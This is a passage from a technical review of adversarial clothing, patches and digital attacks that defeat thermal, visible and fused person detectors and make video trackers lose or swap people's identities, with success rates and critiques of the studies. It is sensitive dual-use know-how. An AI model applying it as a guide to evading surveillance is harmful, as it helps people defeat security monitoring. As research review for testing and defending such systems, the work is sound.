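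Thermal images also have low resolution. Frames in a commonly used dataset of thermal street scenes are 640 × 512 pixels, about a sixth as many pixels as the Hikvision camera records. Fine detail is easily lost at that resolution, and *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) argues that infrared attacks should use smooth, large-scale structures instead of the textures that work in visible light. It reports a 92.59% attack success rate in physical tests with cold patches.

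Many security cameras described as infrared are not thermal. They light the scene with near-infrared lamps and record the reflection, so they work much like ordinary cameras, and the results below don't apply to them.

### Combining two images

A combined system first has to align its two images, because the lenses sit in different places. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, distinguish four designs:

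- *Early fusion* merges the images before detection, for example by adding the thermal image to the red, green and blue ones as a fourth layer.
- *Mid-fusion* processes each image separately at first, then merges the features.
- *Late fusion* makes predictions from each image and merges those.
- *Independent detectors* search each image separately, and the system applies a rule to the two results.

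When the visible and infrared cameras have independent detectors, an attack must defeat both if the system alerts when either finds a person, but only one if the system requires both to agree. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, which makes it appealing at busy sites, but it also makes hiding easier than it would be with a single camera.

### Attacks on thermal cameras alone

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) credits a 2021 study with first showing that thermal person detectors are vulnerable. That study used a board of small heat sources to add bright spots to the image.

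The next year, in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) blocked body heat instead. Their clothing insulated only some areas, which produced a pattern of dark and light patches in the thermal image. In physical tests, it lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for a random pattern and 22.8% for clothing that was insulated all over. Full insulation was much less effective, probably because a uniformly cool torso still has the outline of a person.

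The 2022 clothing looked odd and took seven people 15 days to make. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026; cited by other researchers as a 2025 journal article) put the insulation inside an ordinary-looking coat and computed its layout on three-dimensional models of a body and a garment. They filmed eight volunteers turning on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 m, and ran YOLOv9 on 6,000 images with a confidence threshold of 0.7.

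| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Random pattern | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Computed pattern | 80.1% | 76.9% |

This is one of the better-controlled physical tests because the same volunteers wore all three garments in the same positions. The computed pattern hid at least 79% of otherwise detectable people indoors and 75% outdoors, after correction for people missed in ordinary clothes.

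The coat's success rate stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 m but dropped quickly beyond that, whereas a camera on a lamp post may have to cover 30 m. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, the rate fell from 81% to 61%. The coat also transferred poorly to detectors it was not computed for, succeeding in physical tests 50% of the time on YOLOv8 and 19% on DINO, a transformer. A version computed on three detectors at once raised those figures to 68% and 57%.

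Weather affected the coat differently from printed patterns. The coat worked 75% of the time in fog, almost as often as in sunshine, because thermal radiation passes through fog relatively well. Above about 30 °C, however, the insulated areas approach body temperature and the pattern fades. The formula above suggests that the detector would also struggle in such heat, since a person then emits little more than the surroundings do.

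### A patch that changes with the background

In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed emissivity rather than heat. A voltage switches the cells of their panel between higher and lower emissivity, so the wearer can choose a pattern to suit the scene. They present the panel as battlefield camouflage.

The first tests used fixed patches. The detector found 98.7% of people without a patch at 2 to 8 m, using a threshold of 0.3. That threshold is much more permissive than the 0.7 used for the insulated coat, which makes hiding harder. The tests covered only scenes with one person.

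| Patch | Success against vegetation | Success in urban scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general pattern | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Fixed, pattern for vegetation | 91.2% | 31.0% |
| Fixed, pattern for urban scenes | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Switchable panel, pattern for vegetation | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Switchable panel, pattern for urban scenes | 68.6% | 56.3% |

The background affects how well a patch works. The fixed patch for vegetation was the most effective in vegetation and the least effective in the city, so a success rate from one type of site is a poor guide to the rate at another.

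The case for the switchable panel is weaker. Chen and colleagues claim that switching improves the success rate by 13 to 15%, but that compares the right pattern with the wrong one. A wearer who always chose correctly would achieve success rates of 82.4% against vegetation and 56.3% in urban scenes, while the general fixed patch achieved 82.4% and 52.8% without electronics. The abstract gives 91.55% as the highest rate for dynamic patches, but the results for the panel itself never exceeded 82.4%. The panel has fewer cells than the fixed patches, which may partly explain its weakness.

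The detector also made a large difference. In digital tests the attack succeeded 81% of the time on YOLOv5 and 24% on YOLOv8.

### Patterns for two separate detectors

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, based their attack on the shape of a patch, because both kinds of camera record it. A patch with a different temperature from the body has the same outline in both images, so they adjusted the outline until it lowered the scores of a visible detector and an infrared one. They reported success rates of 73.33% and 69.17%. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) computed an infrared patch and a visible one separately, without using the detectors' parameters, and combined them into a single object.

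The shape patch did much worse when other teams tested it. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues filmed volunteers holding it, and visible and thermal versions of YOLOv11 missed 21.0% and 22.2% of people, compared with 9.4% and 11.6% when people wore ordinary clothes. Much of the drop in effectiveness may come from the viewing angle, because the team filmed from all sides and a flat patch works only from near the front. Chen and colleagues measured a similar rate, 21.3%, in a digital test on YOLOv5.

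*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025; published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026) describes a garment with a pattern that the wearer can turn on. The garment looks like a plain black T-shirt until heating elements warm it. The heat makes the black surface transparent, revealing the printed pattern, and creates a warm shape in the thermal image. The change takes up to 50 seconds, so the wearer has to start it before coming into view. Anyone checking the site's cameras beforehand, while the pattern is off, would notice no fault.

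The digital results differ sharply between the two sensors:

| Detector | Visible images (INRIA) | Infrared images (LLVIP) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 80.2% |

These rates include only people whom the detector had found without the patch, at a threshold of 0.5. The garment seems much more effective against the thermal detector, and a visible detector running beside it would probably still find about half the people or more.

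Long and colleagues report physical success above 80% across rooms, lifts, shops and streets. This is higher than any of their digital rates for visible images, even though attacks usually weaken in physical tests. They made the shirts from the ten patches that had done best digitally, which may explain part of the difference. For the physical tests, they don't report separate results for each sensor, the number of wearers or a clean baseline. Their example images show the shirt working up to 30 m away and within a viewing angle of 35°. Beyond 30 m, the visible detector found the wearer again, but the thermal detector still did not.

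Long and colleagues computed the shape against an infrared detector and the colours against a visible one, although they describe fooling a "dual-modal detector". Their results, like those of Wei, Huang and colleagues, therefore apply to two separate detectors and do not show whether the attack would work on a network that merges the images.

### Attacks on fused detectors

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested all four designs physically. Each area of their clothing targets one sensor, either with printed colour or by changing the thermal image. Five volunteers, in groups of two to four, wore the clothing or one of the controls indoors and outdoors between morning and nightfall. The team filmed them from every side at 2 to 15 m with a phone and a thermal camera, and extracted 5,220 image pairs from the videos. They counted a detection only if it had a confidence of at least 0.6 and an IoU of at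 least 0.5. The last column corrects for people missed in ordinary clothes, using the same formula as for the weather tests.

| Detector | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed with a random pattern | Missed with the computed pattern | Hidden, among people otherwise detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% | 69% |
| Mid-fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% | 71% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% | 75% |
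| Visible only (YOLOv11) | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% | 57% |
| Thermal only (YOLOv11) | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% | 60% |

Fusion did not protect detectors against a pattern designed for fused detection. Random patterns had almost no effect, so the computed arrangement caused the failures. The fused detectors missed more people than either single-sensor detector did, even when people wore ordinary clothes. This may be due to the age of the networks rather than to fusion, because the three fused detectors come from a 2022 study and YOLOv11 is newer. A fair comparison would require training the same network on visible images, on thermal images and on both, then testing all three versions on the same people.

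An attacker would rarely know which detector a site uses. In digital tests, patterns computed for a single fused detector made the pair of YOLOv11 detectors fail at most 1% of the time, but made another independent pair fail 49% to 92% of the time. So separating the detectors does not reliably stop a pattern from working on other systems. A pattern computed against all four designs at once succeeded 76% to 99% of the time on four other systems.

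Older attacks have done less well against fused detectors. Zhu, Ming and colleagues tested three earlier dual-sensor patches, including CDUPatch, against COMO, a detector that merges visible and infrared images. On LLVIP, a set of paired low-light images, the patches hid 20% to 24% of people, compared with 7% for a random patch. Their explanation is that the patches alter a person's appearance but leave the person in the same place in both images, so the detector can still match the two. They also write that dual-sensor patches are much stronger than patterns designed for one sensor, but several single-sensor patterns hid 33% to 38% of people from COMO on LLVIP after the team generated infrared counterparts for them.

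Their own attack hid 57% of people from COMO by exploiting the alignment between the visible and infrared images. It adds a patch and edits the infrared image to move the person slightly to one side, so the network merges a person in one image with empty background in the other. In a separate test on vehicles filmed from drones, this shift raised the success rate from 44% to 60%.

No garment can move a person's heat to one side, so the full attack needs access to the video. However, a badly synchronised pair of cameras can accidentally produce a similar mismatch. Someone walking at 1.5 m a second moves 15 cm in a tenth of a second, which is 30 pixels on the Hikvision camera at 5 m. Zhu, Ming and colleagues always combined the shift with a patch, so their results do not show how many people ordinary misalignment would hide.

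In the vehicle test, a patch with no infrared counterpart also hid 32% of vehicles from the fused detector, so an intact infrared image may not be enough to prevent missed detections. The network had learned to use both images together, and bad evidence from the visible image could apparently outweigh good evidence from the infrared one.

### Whether a second sensor makes a system safer

A thermal camera helps against someone wearing only a printed pattern if its detector can raise an alert on its own. When the clothing targeted both sensors, the two YOLOv11 detectors missed 61.2% and 64.4% of people. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues do not report how often both detectors missed the same person in the physical tests, so the remaining protection can only be estimated.

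| Rule for an alert | Smallest possible share missed | Largest possible share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector finds the person | 25.6% | 61.2% |
| Both detectors find the person | 64.4% | 100% |

If the detectors' errors were independent, alerting when either one detects a person would miss 39% of people. The true figure is probably higher, because distance and posture affect both images at once. Even in the worst case, this rule misses no more people than the better detector alone, whereas a fused network offers no such guarantee.

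Raising an alarm whenever either detector fires leads to more false alarms. If one detector raises five a night and the other four, staff may have to review nine. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest that a site could treat a disagreement between the sensors as a reason for a closer look instead of a full alarm. This would not help against clothing that defeats both detectors, because the sensors would not disagree.

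## How a tracker loses a person

Most success rates for adversarial patches and clothing measure missed detections in individual frames. A tracker keeps a record of each person between frames, so it can continue following someone after a missed detection if the detector finds them again soon enough. To make the tracker lose someone, an attack has to either prevent detection for longer than the tracker keeps that record or corrupt the record.

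### Predict, match, delete

Many trackers build on SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, designed to be as simple and fast as possible. *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) still describes it as the foundation of the other trackers it reviews. For every new frame, SORT goes through four steps:

1. It predicts where each tracked person's box will be.
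2. It compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes and finds the best overall pairing by overlap, rejecting pairs that overlap too little.
3. It corrects the position and speed of each matched track.
4. It starts a track for each unmatched box and deletes tracks that have gone too long without a match.

The prediction assumes that people keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed:

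$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\dot u_t\,\Delta t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+\dot v_t\,\Delta t .$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical positions of the box's centre, $\dot u$ and $\dot v$ are its speeds, and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements, then combines the prediction with the matching detection $z$. For the horizontal position,

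$$u_{\text{new}}=u_{\text{predicted}}+K\,(z-u_{\text{predicted}}),$$

where $K$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises when detections are more reliable than predictions. Suppose a woman is at pixel 100 and moving right at 4 pixels a frame. The filter predicts 104, the detector finds her at 107, and with a $K$ of 0.6 the new estimate is 105.8. The filter also raises its estimate of her speed, because she moved further than predicted.

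If no detection matches, the filter uses the prediction as the new position and predicts again from there. The track's lifetime limits how long this can continue. Bewley and colleagues deleted a track after a single missed frame, so a person who reappeared got a new number. They did this because the assumption of constant speed predicts real movement poorly and because early deletion saves computation.

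Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, extended the lifetime to 30 frames, or one second at 30 frames a second. Their tracker, DeepSORT, also compares people's appearance. It switched identities 781 times on a standard test, compared with 1,423 for SORT, but false detections rose from 8,698 to 12,852. Wojke and colleagues attribute this rise to the long lifetime, which made it easier for occasional false detections on fixed objects to join up into tracks. DeepSORT also deletes a new track unless the detector finds the person in each of its first three frames.

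ByteTrack (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) has the same 30-frame lifetime but also uses boxes that other trackers discard. It first matches boxes that score above 0.6, then tries to match the weaker ones to any tracks left over. If a person's score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 as somebody walks in front of them, the weak box can continue the existing track, but it can't start a new one. An attack therefore has to push the score lower to interrupt a track than to prevent one from starting.

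### How far a prediction can be trusted

A track can still fail within its lifetime, because the prediction drifts away from the person. Cao, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Observation-Centric SORT*, show that the drift grows in proportion to the length of the gap. If each position estimate has a typical error of $\sigma$ pixels, and the speed comes from the difference between two positions, the typical error after $T$ frames without a detection is

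$$\sqrt{2}\,T\sigma .$$

Cao and colleagues write that ten missed frames can produce a position error as large as a nearby pedestrian, about 50 × 300 pixels, even if $\sigma$ is only 1. Their formula gives a typical error of 14 pixels, so an error that large would be unusual. A 14-pixel sideways error leaves the predicted and true boxes with an IoU of 0.56, which is enough for a match.

ByteTrack rejects matches with an IoU below 0.2. Boxes 50 pixels wide fall below this threshold once they are more than 33 pixels apart horizontally. The typical error in predicted position reaches this distance after about 24 frames, before the track's lifetime ends. The real filter should do somewhat better because it estimates speed from more than two frames.

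A change in a person's movement can cause a larger prediction error than noise does. Suppose a man is walking at 2 pixels a frame, close to the average that Cao and colleagues give for a standard set of training videos, and stops just after the detector starts missing him. The predicted box keeps moving at his earlier speed, so after 17 frames it is 34 pixels away from him. If the detector then finds him again, ByteTrack starts a new track with a new number.

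Cao and colleagues also found that SORT often loses a person again soon after recovering them, because the speed estimate is still wrong. Their tracker corrects the estimate by drawing a path between the last detection before the gap and the first one after it, then rerunning the filter along that path.

### Runs of missed frames

A tracker with a 30-frame lifetime deletes a track only after an unbroken run of missed frames. If a detector misses a person in 90% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of a given 30 frames is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. The table gives the same calculation for other miss rates.

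| Share of frames missed | Chance of missing a given 30 frames | Chance of missing a given 60 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 64.4% (AdvSerial, filmed while walking) | about 2 in a million | almost zero |
| 90% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| 98.3% | 60% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% |

However, a person who walks through the scene for 20 seconds appears in 600 frames, and a long gap could start at almost any of them. If the detector misses the person in each frame independently with 90% probability, the chance of at least one 30-frame gap during the walk is about 94%. Bridging short gaps therefore gives much less protection over a whole visit than the 4% suggests.

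Starting a track is also difficult at this miss rate. DeepSORT needs three detections in a row to confirm a track, and the chance of getting them at least once in the 600 frames is about 42%. The tracker may therefore never confirm a track for someone who enters the scene already wearing an effective pattern.

Real misses are correlated, because consecutive frames show nearly the same posture, angle, distance and light. In Huang and colleagues' filmed tests, AdvSerial clothing hid people in far more frames when they stood still than when they walked. A wearer who stops for a few seconds would therefore probably produce a cluster of misses.

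Correlation between misses can change the result even when the overall miss rate stays the same. Suppose misses come in runs that average 45 frames, separated by runs of detections that average 5 frames. The detector still misses 90% of frames, but the chance of missing all of a given 30 frames rises from 4% to about 47%. About two-thirds of the reappearances last the three frames that DeepSORT needs. The record would then show one walk as several short tracks with different numbers.

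Regular movement could have the opposite effect. A walking person takes roughly two steps a second, or one every 12 or 13 frames at 25 frames a second. If each step briefly exposes enough of the body for a detection, no gap reaches 30 frames. A tester therefore needs the lengths of the gaps as well as the overall miss rate.

### Moving the box instead of removing it

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) made the best-known argument that trackers protect against missed detections. They studied vehicles seen from a moving car, using a tracker that kept unmatched tracks for 60 frames, or two seconds. They concluded that an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate of at least 98% to affect tracking, which no existing attack had achieved.

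The 98% figure is 59 out of 60 frames expressed as a percentage, and Jia and colleagues did not measure it as a threshold. If the attack fails in even one of the 60 frames, the tracker can find the object again. If the detector's misses are independent, a 98.3% success rate would hide the object for all 60 frames only 36% of the time, and raising that to 95% would require a success rate of about 99.9%. If the misses are strongly correlated, a much lower average success rate could hide the object for all 60 frames.

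Hiding attacks that lasted fewer than 60 frames also succeeded up to about 25% of the time. Jia and colleagues explain that the view sometimes changed while the object was missing, for example when the car turned, so the prediction no longer matched the object when it reappeared. The same kind of mismatch separated the man who stopped walking from his track.

Jia and colleagues' alternative, tracker hijacking, exploits the correction step. It removes the true box and makes the detector report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough to the prediction for the tracker to accept it, so the filter estimates the wrong speed. Once the attack stops, the detector reports the true position again, but the track may be too far from it to match.

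Suppose a false detection changes the estimated speed by 12 pixels a frame, and the detector then misses the person for three frames. The prediction drifts 36 pixels from where it would otherwise have been. If the boxes are 50 pixels wide, that drift prevents a match under ByteTrack's rule.

Jia and colleagues tested hijacking on 20 driving clips and counted an attack as successful if the object no longer matched any existing track after the attack stopped. Hijacking needed only two or three attacked frames on average. Attacks on three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Attacks on one frame succeeded 30% or 50% of the time, depending on how noisy the filter assumed the detections to be.

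A successful attack of this kind hides the object only briefly. The tracker required six detections before starting a new track, so the object was missing from its output for a fifth of a second, while the false track could survive for two seconds. This could cause a self-driving car to brake or crash. A surveillance operator might not notice the brief absence, but the tracker would give the person a new number, breaking the link to their earlier path.

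The experiment gives little evidence of how easily a person could do this in front of a camera. It altered digital video, used full knowledge of the detector, and involved no people. Jia and colleagues also hand-picked the 20 clips from 100 random ones to suit the attack. In Liang and colleagues' tests, patches designed to hide people rarely moved the box that ordinary detectors drew. A patch designed to displace the box might do better, but a garment would have to displace it at the right moment as the wearer moved.

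### AdvSerial's tracking test

Huang and colleagues tested their AdvSerial clothing on four trackers, apparently in simulated footage. QDTrack compares the appearance of many regions between frames. SiamRPN++ follows one chosen target by comparing it with a stored image, without using a person detector. The table shows their "attack success rate tracking" (ASR-T) and the longest continuous loss.

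| Tracker | ASR-T, no attack | ASR-T, AdvReal | ASR-T, AdvSerial | Longest loss, no attack | Longest loss, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 28.6% | 56.7% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 61.5% | 89.5% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 36.9% | 29.2% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

This seems at first to contradict Jia and colleagues. If an attack must hide a person in 98% of frames to defeat a tracker, a pattern that hides people in about 90% should rarely succeed, yet its success rate against ByteTrack is 89.5%.

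The two studies probably measured different things. Huang and colleagues never define ASR-T, but eight of the 12 percentages match whole numbers of frames out of 130. The percentages for SiamRPN++ correspond to 6, 6 and 8 frames, which are the lengths of its longest losses. ASR-T therefore looks like the share of frames in which the tracker lost the person, rather than the share of tracks that the attack destroyed.

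The distinction is especially important for ByteTrack, which keeps an unmatched track in memory but doesn't output a box for it. If the detector misses someone for 20 frames and the track then resumes under the same track number, a frame-based measure counts 20 failures, while Jia and colleagues would count none. An operator who needs a live position would care about the 20 frames, but an investigator reconstructing the person's route could still follow the track number.

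AdvSerial nevertheless seems to have broken some tracks. Its longest losses were 74 frames on DeepSORT and 47 on ByteTrack, which exceed the 30-frame lifetime that both trackers normally use. With Jia and colleagues' 60-frame lifetime, ByteTrack could have kept the track, but DeepSORT would still have deleted it.

The misses appear to have been clustered. If each clip had 130 frames and DeepSORT had an independent 56.7% chance of losing the person in each frame, a clip would contain about 32 separate gaps, but Huang and colleagues report an average of 5.3. DeepSORT itself may cause some of this clustering, because its three-frame rule for new tracks can join several gaps in detection into one longer loss.

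These long losses are hard to reconcile with another simulation in the paper. At a virtual road junction, AdvSerial's longest run of missed detections on YOLOv2 was typically about 11 frames and never more than about 29. A tracker with a 30-frame lifetime would have kept every track through those gaps, provided its predictions stayed close enough. The tracking test may have used a different detector or different clips, but Huang and colleagues don't specify either.

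The paper attributes ByteTrack's weakness to detection scores too low for its second round of matching, and QDTrack's resistance to its use of information from earlier frames. Both explanations are uncertain because detector details are missing. QDTrack's original version uses Faster R-CNN, and patterns computed on YOLO detectors transfer poorly to it, so the detector may explain part of QDTrack's resistance. AdvReal also worked better than AdvSerial on QDTrack, which the paper doesn't discuss.

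QDTrack's longest loss did not change under AdvSerial, but its average number of interruptions rose from 3.1 to 7.9. Its identity-switch figure stayed at 1.00, so it apparently bridged these short gaps without changing the person's ID. ByteTrack's figure rose from 1.00 to 2.10. All three multi-person trackers scored exactly 1.00 without the attack, which suggests that the figure counts the IDs assigned to a person. If so, AdvSerial caused about one extra ID change on ByteTrack.

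### Trackers that follow one chosen person

AdvSerial attacks person detectors, so it had almost no effect on SiamRPN++, which doesn't have one. Trackers like SiamRPN++ suit a drone or a motorised camera that has to keep one selected person in view. They can still fail if an attack targets the way they compare images.

In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) attacked GOTURN, a neural network that tracks a person from frame to frame. GOTURN takes the area around the person's previous box, twice the box's width and height, compares it with the same area in the previous frame, and outputs a new box. The researchers computed poster textures intended to make the tracker switch from a person walking past to the poster.

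The search area makes this error hard to correct. If the tracker fixes on a stationary poster with a box 50 pixels wide, it searches an area 100 pixels wide around it. A person walking away at 2 pixels a frame leaves that area completely after about 38 frames. GOTURN then cannot find the person because, unlike some trackers, it does not receive new detections from the whole frame.

Wiyatno and Xu measured the attack by how much the average IoU between the tracker's box and the person fell when an adversarial texture replaced a harmless one on the same poster. This comparison removes the effect of walking past an ordinary poster. When the IoU fell by about 0.2, tracking worsened in front of the poster but recovered afterwards. When it fell by more than 0.4, the error was lasting and the tracker consistently lost the person.

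Wiyatno and Xu computed adversarial textures in simulation, then showed them on a 50-inch television and filmed people with a drone. The tracker locked strongly onto the screen in 57 of 80 runs (71%) with a stationary drone, but in only 6 of 18 (33%) when the drone used the tracker's output to follow the person. They found that the moving drone's momentum often brought the person back into focus, and that motion blur and changing reflections weakened the texture's effect. With only 18 runs, the true rate for a moving drone could plausibly be from 13% to 59%.

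The conditions favoured the attack. Wiyatno and Xu had trained the network themselves, knew its parameters, and corrected the camera images for the room's lighting before each test. In simulation, the attack failed when they halved the poster's size. They also suspected that parts of the textures resembled the simulated people in the tracker's training data. If so, a tracker trained only on real people might be harder to fool.

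Nguyen and colleagues describe a later physical attack on trackers that, like SiamRPN++, compare a stored image of the target with the current search area. Its developers report that it significantly degraded trackers in several real-world settings. AdvSerial's failure against SiamRPN++ is therefore weak evidence that such trackers are robust.

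## How a tracker confuses one person with another

A tracker confuses two people during association, when it matches new boxes to tracks. Both tracks continue without a gap, but each now follows the wrong person. When a tracker loses someone instead, it usually gives them a new number when they return, so an investigator can see where the record breaks.

### The cost matrix

For each new frame, the tracker builds a cost matrix, a table with one row per predicted box and one column per detected box. Each entry measures how poorly the two boxes match. A tracker that uses only position can set each entry to one minus the IoU. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total. With twenty people, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, and the algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

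Suppose a woman on track 1 passes close to a man on track 2. The table shows the overlaps in the original frame and in a slightly altered version.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of track 1 with the woman | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Overlap of track 2 with the man | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Overlap of track 1 with the man | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Overlap of track 2 with the woman | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Total cost of keeping the numbers | 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 | 0.36 + 0.41 = 0.77 |
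| Total cost of exchanging them | 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 | 0.34 + 0.39 = 0.73 |

Each overlap changes by only 0.06, but that is enough to make the algorithm exchange the numbers. If two boxes are 50 pixels wide, sliding one about two pixels further away lowers their IoU from 0.70 to 0.64. The algorithm also doesn't account for how close the decision was, so it makes the same firm assignment with a margin of 0.04 as with a margin of 0.40.

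Appearance can prevent such errors. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, describe how the tracker FairMOT combines the two kinds of evidence:

$$d=\lambda\, d_{\text{box}}+(1-\lambda)\, d_{\text{appearance}} .$$

Here $d_{\text{appearance}}$ compares the re-identification embedding of a detection with the one stored for the track, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of position. FairMOT measures $d_{\text{box}}$ differently from the example above, but the principle is the same. If both terms have equal weight in the altered frame, and each person's appearance distance is 0.2 from their own record and 0.6 from the other's, the total distance is 0.585 for keeping the numbers and 0.965 for exchanging them. The tracker chooses the lower total, so it correctly keeps them. If both people wear similar dark coats and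 the distance to the other's record is only 0.21, the total for exchanging falls to 0.575, and the tracker wrongly exchanges the numbers.

A wrong match tends to last because the tracker learns from it. It corrects the position and speed of track 1 using the man's box, and it blends his appearance into the stored record:

$$a_t=\alpha\, a_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\, f_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is the record and $f_t$ is the embedding from the current frame. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.9, the man accounts for 65% of the record after 10 frames and 96% after 30. By then he fits track 1 better than the woman does, and the tracker has no reason to switch back.

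### Scoring identities

Researchers commonly use three measures of identity errors, and an attack can look severe on one and mild on another.

The simplest is a count of identity switches.

*IDF1* pairs each track number with one person in whatever way gives the most correct detections. It then divides the number of correctly identified detections by the average of the true and reported numbers of detections:

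$$\text{IDF1}=\frac{N_{\text{correct identity}}}{\tfrac12\,(N_{\text{true}}+N_{\text{reported}})} .$$

*HOTA*, short for higher order tracking accuracy, combines detection and association:

$$\text{HOTA}=\sqrt{\text{DetA}\times\text{AssA}} .$$

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the total number of correct, missed and false detections. AssA is the average score of all correct detections. Each correct detection belongs to a reported track and a real person's path, and its score is the number of frames the two have in common divided by the number of frames that either covers. The published HOTA figure is an average over a range of IoU thresholds.

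Suppose two people are in view for 100 frames, and the detector finds both perfectly in every frame.

| What the tracker does | Identity switches | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both numbers throughout | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Exchanges the numbers halfway and never corrects them | 2 | 50% | 58% |
| Exchanges the numbers for two frames, then corrects them | 4 | 98% | 97% |

The simple count makes the brief error look twice as bad as the permanent one. IDF1 and HOTA are much better guides for reconstructing where a person went.

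### Attacks where two people cross

Tracklet-Switch, a digital, white-box attack by Lin and colleagues, adds faint noise to a few frames when two people overlap in the picture. It targets this moment because the tracker's scores for the correct and swapped assignments are closest then. One part of the noise makes each person's embedding resemble the other person's record, and another moves each detected box towards the other person's predicted position.

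They tested it on FairMOT and on a version of ByteTrack that used only position. They altered at most 20 frames per person and counted an attack as successful if the tracker stopped linking the person to the original track. For comparison, they tried hiding the person from the detector and using Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking, which shifts the person's box to one side. MOT17 and MOT20 are standard sets of pedestrian videos, and MOT20 is much more crowded.

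| Tracker and videos | Hiding the person | Hijacking | Tracklet-Switch | Frames that Tracklet-Switch needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT, MOT17 | 82.8% | 79.2% | 91.0% | 4.7 |
| ByteTrack, MOT17 | 70.4% | 67.5% | 91.1% | 4.2 |
| FairMOT, MOT20 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 96.5% | 3.9 |
| ByteTrack, MOT20 | 61.9% | 58.7% | 94.8% | 3.5 |

Lin and colleagues claim success above 95% in their abstract, but only one of the six combinations of tracker and dataset reached that, and the lowest was 89.9%. The rates also cover only people who overlapped someone else with an IoU above 0.2. They estimate that about 80% of people in most scenes and 90% in dense ones meet this condition, so it excludes few people in a busy station but could exclude most in a quiet car park.

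Hiding broke 62% to 70% of tracks on ByteTrack, and the successful attacks needed only six or seven frames on average, far fewer than the 30-frame lifetime of a track would suggest. This is probably because Lin and colleagues began each attack when somebody else was close by. If the detector misses one of two overlapping people, the other's box may be the nearest match for both tracks, so the tracker can assign that box to the missing person's track. The calculations in the previous section assumed that nobody else was near enough to take over the track, which is often untrue in a crowd.

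Matching people by appearance did little to protect FairMOT. When Lin and colleagues removed the part of the attack aimed at appearance embeddings, the attack's success rate on MOT17 fell only from 91.0% to 90.0%. Removing the part that moves the boxes lowered it to 81.2%. In one pair of people they examined closely, the embeddings became more similar to the wrong records during the crossing even without an attack. When two people overlap, each person's box contains part of the other, so the embedding describes both.

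Lin and colleagues tested only trackers that assign identities frame by frame. They acknowledge that they have not attacked software that reviews a whole recording afterwards, which can use the minutes before and after a crossing to correct a wrong match.

### Attacks on appearance alone

BankTweak (2025) targets the stored embeddings directly. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, say it alters them so that the tracker gives the wrong pairs higher similarity scores. They consider it impractical because the attacker must be able to access the running system and inject noise into the embeddings. An attacker with that access could probably change the track numbers directly.

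A system that follows people between cameras depends on embeddings much more heavily than one that tracks them within a single camera's view. Cameras at opposite ends of a station share no view, so the system has no predicted box to compare and must rely on appearance and perhaps on how long the walk between them should take. It also has more candidates to choose from. If each stranger has an independent 0.5% chance of resembling a stored record more closely than the right person does, then with 200 strangers to consider, the system will err 63% of the time. An attack that makes an embedding only slightly less distinctive could therefore do a great deal of harm between cameras even if it does little within one camera's view. Lin and colleagues believe that Tracklet-Switch could be adapted to tracking across several cameras, but they did not test it.

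### Attacks that add boxes

Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, explain that F&F, an attack from 2023, erases a person's true detection box and puts several false boxes of similar size around its position. The tracker starts new tracks for the false boxes. When the attack stops and the true box returns, the tracker assigns it to one of the new tracks, and the person continues under a new number. According to Wang and colleagues, F&F works only on digital video and fails against advanced trackers that also compare appearance. The false boxes move erratically, which a consistency check might catch.

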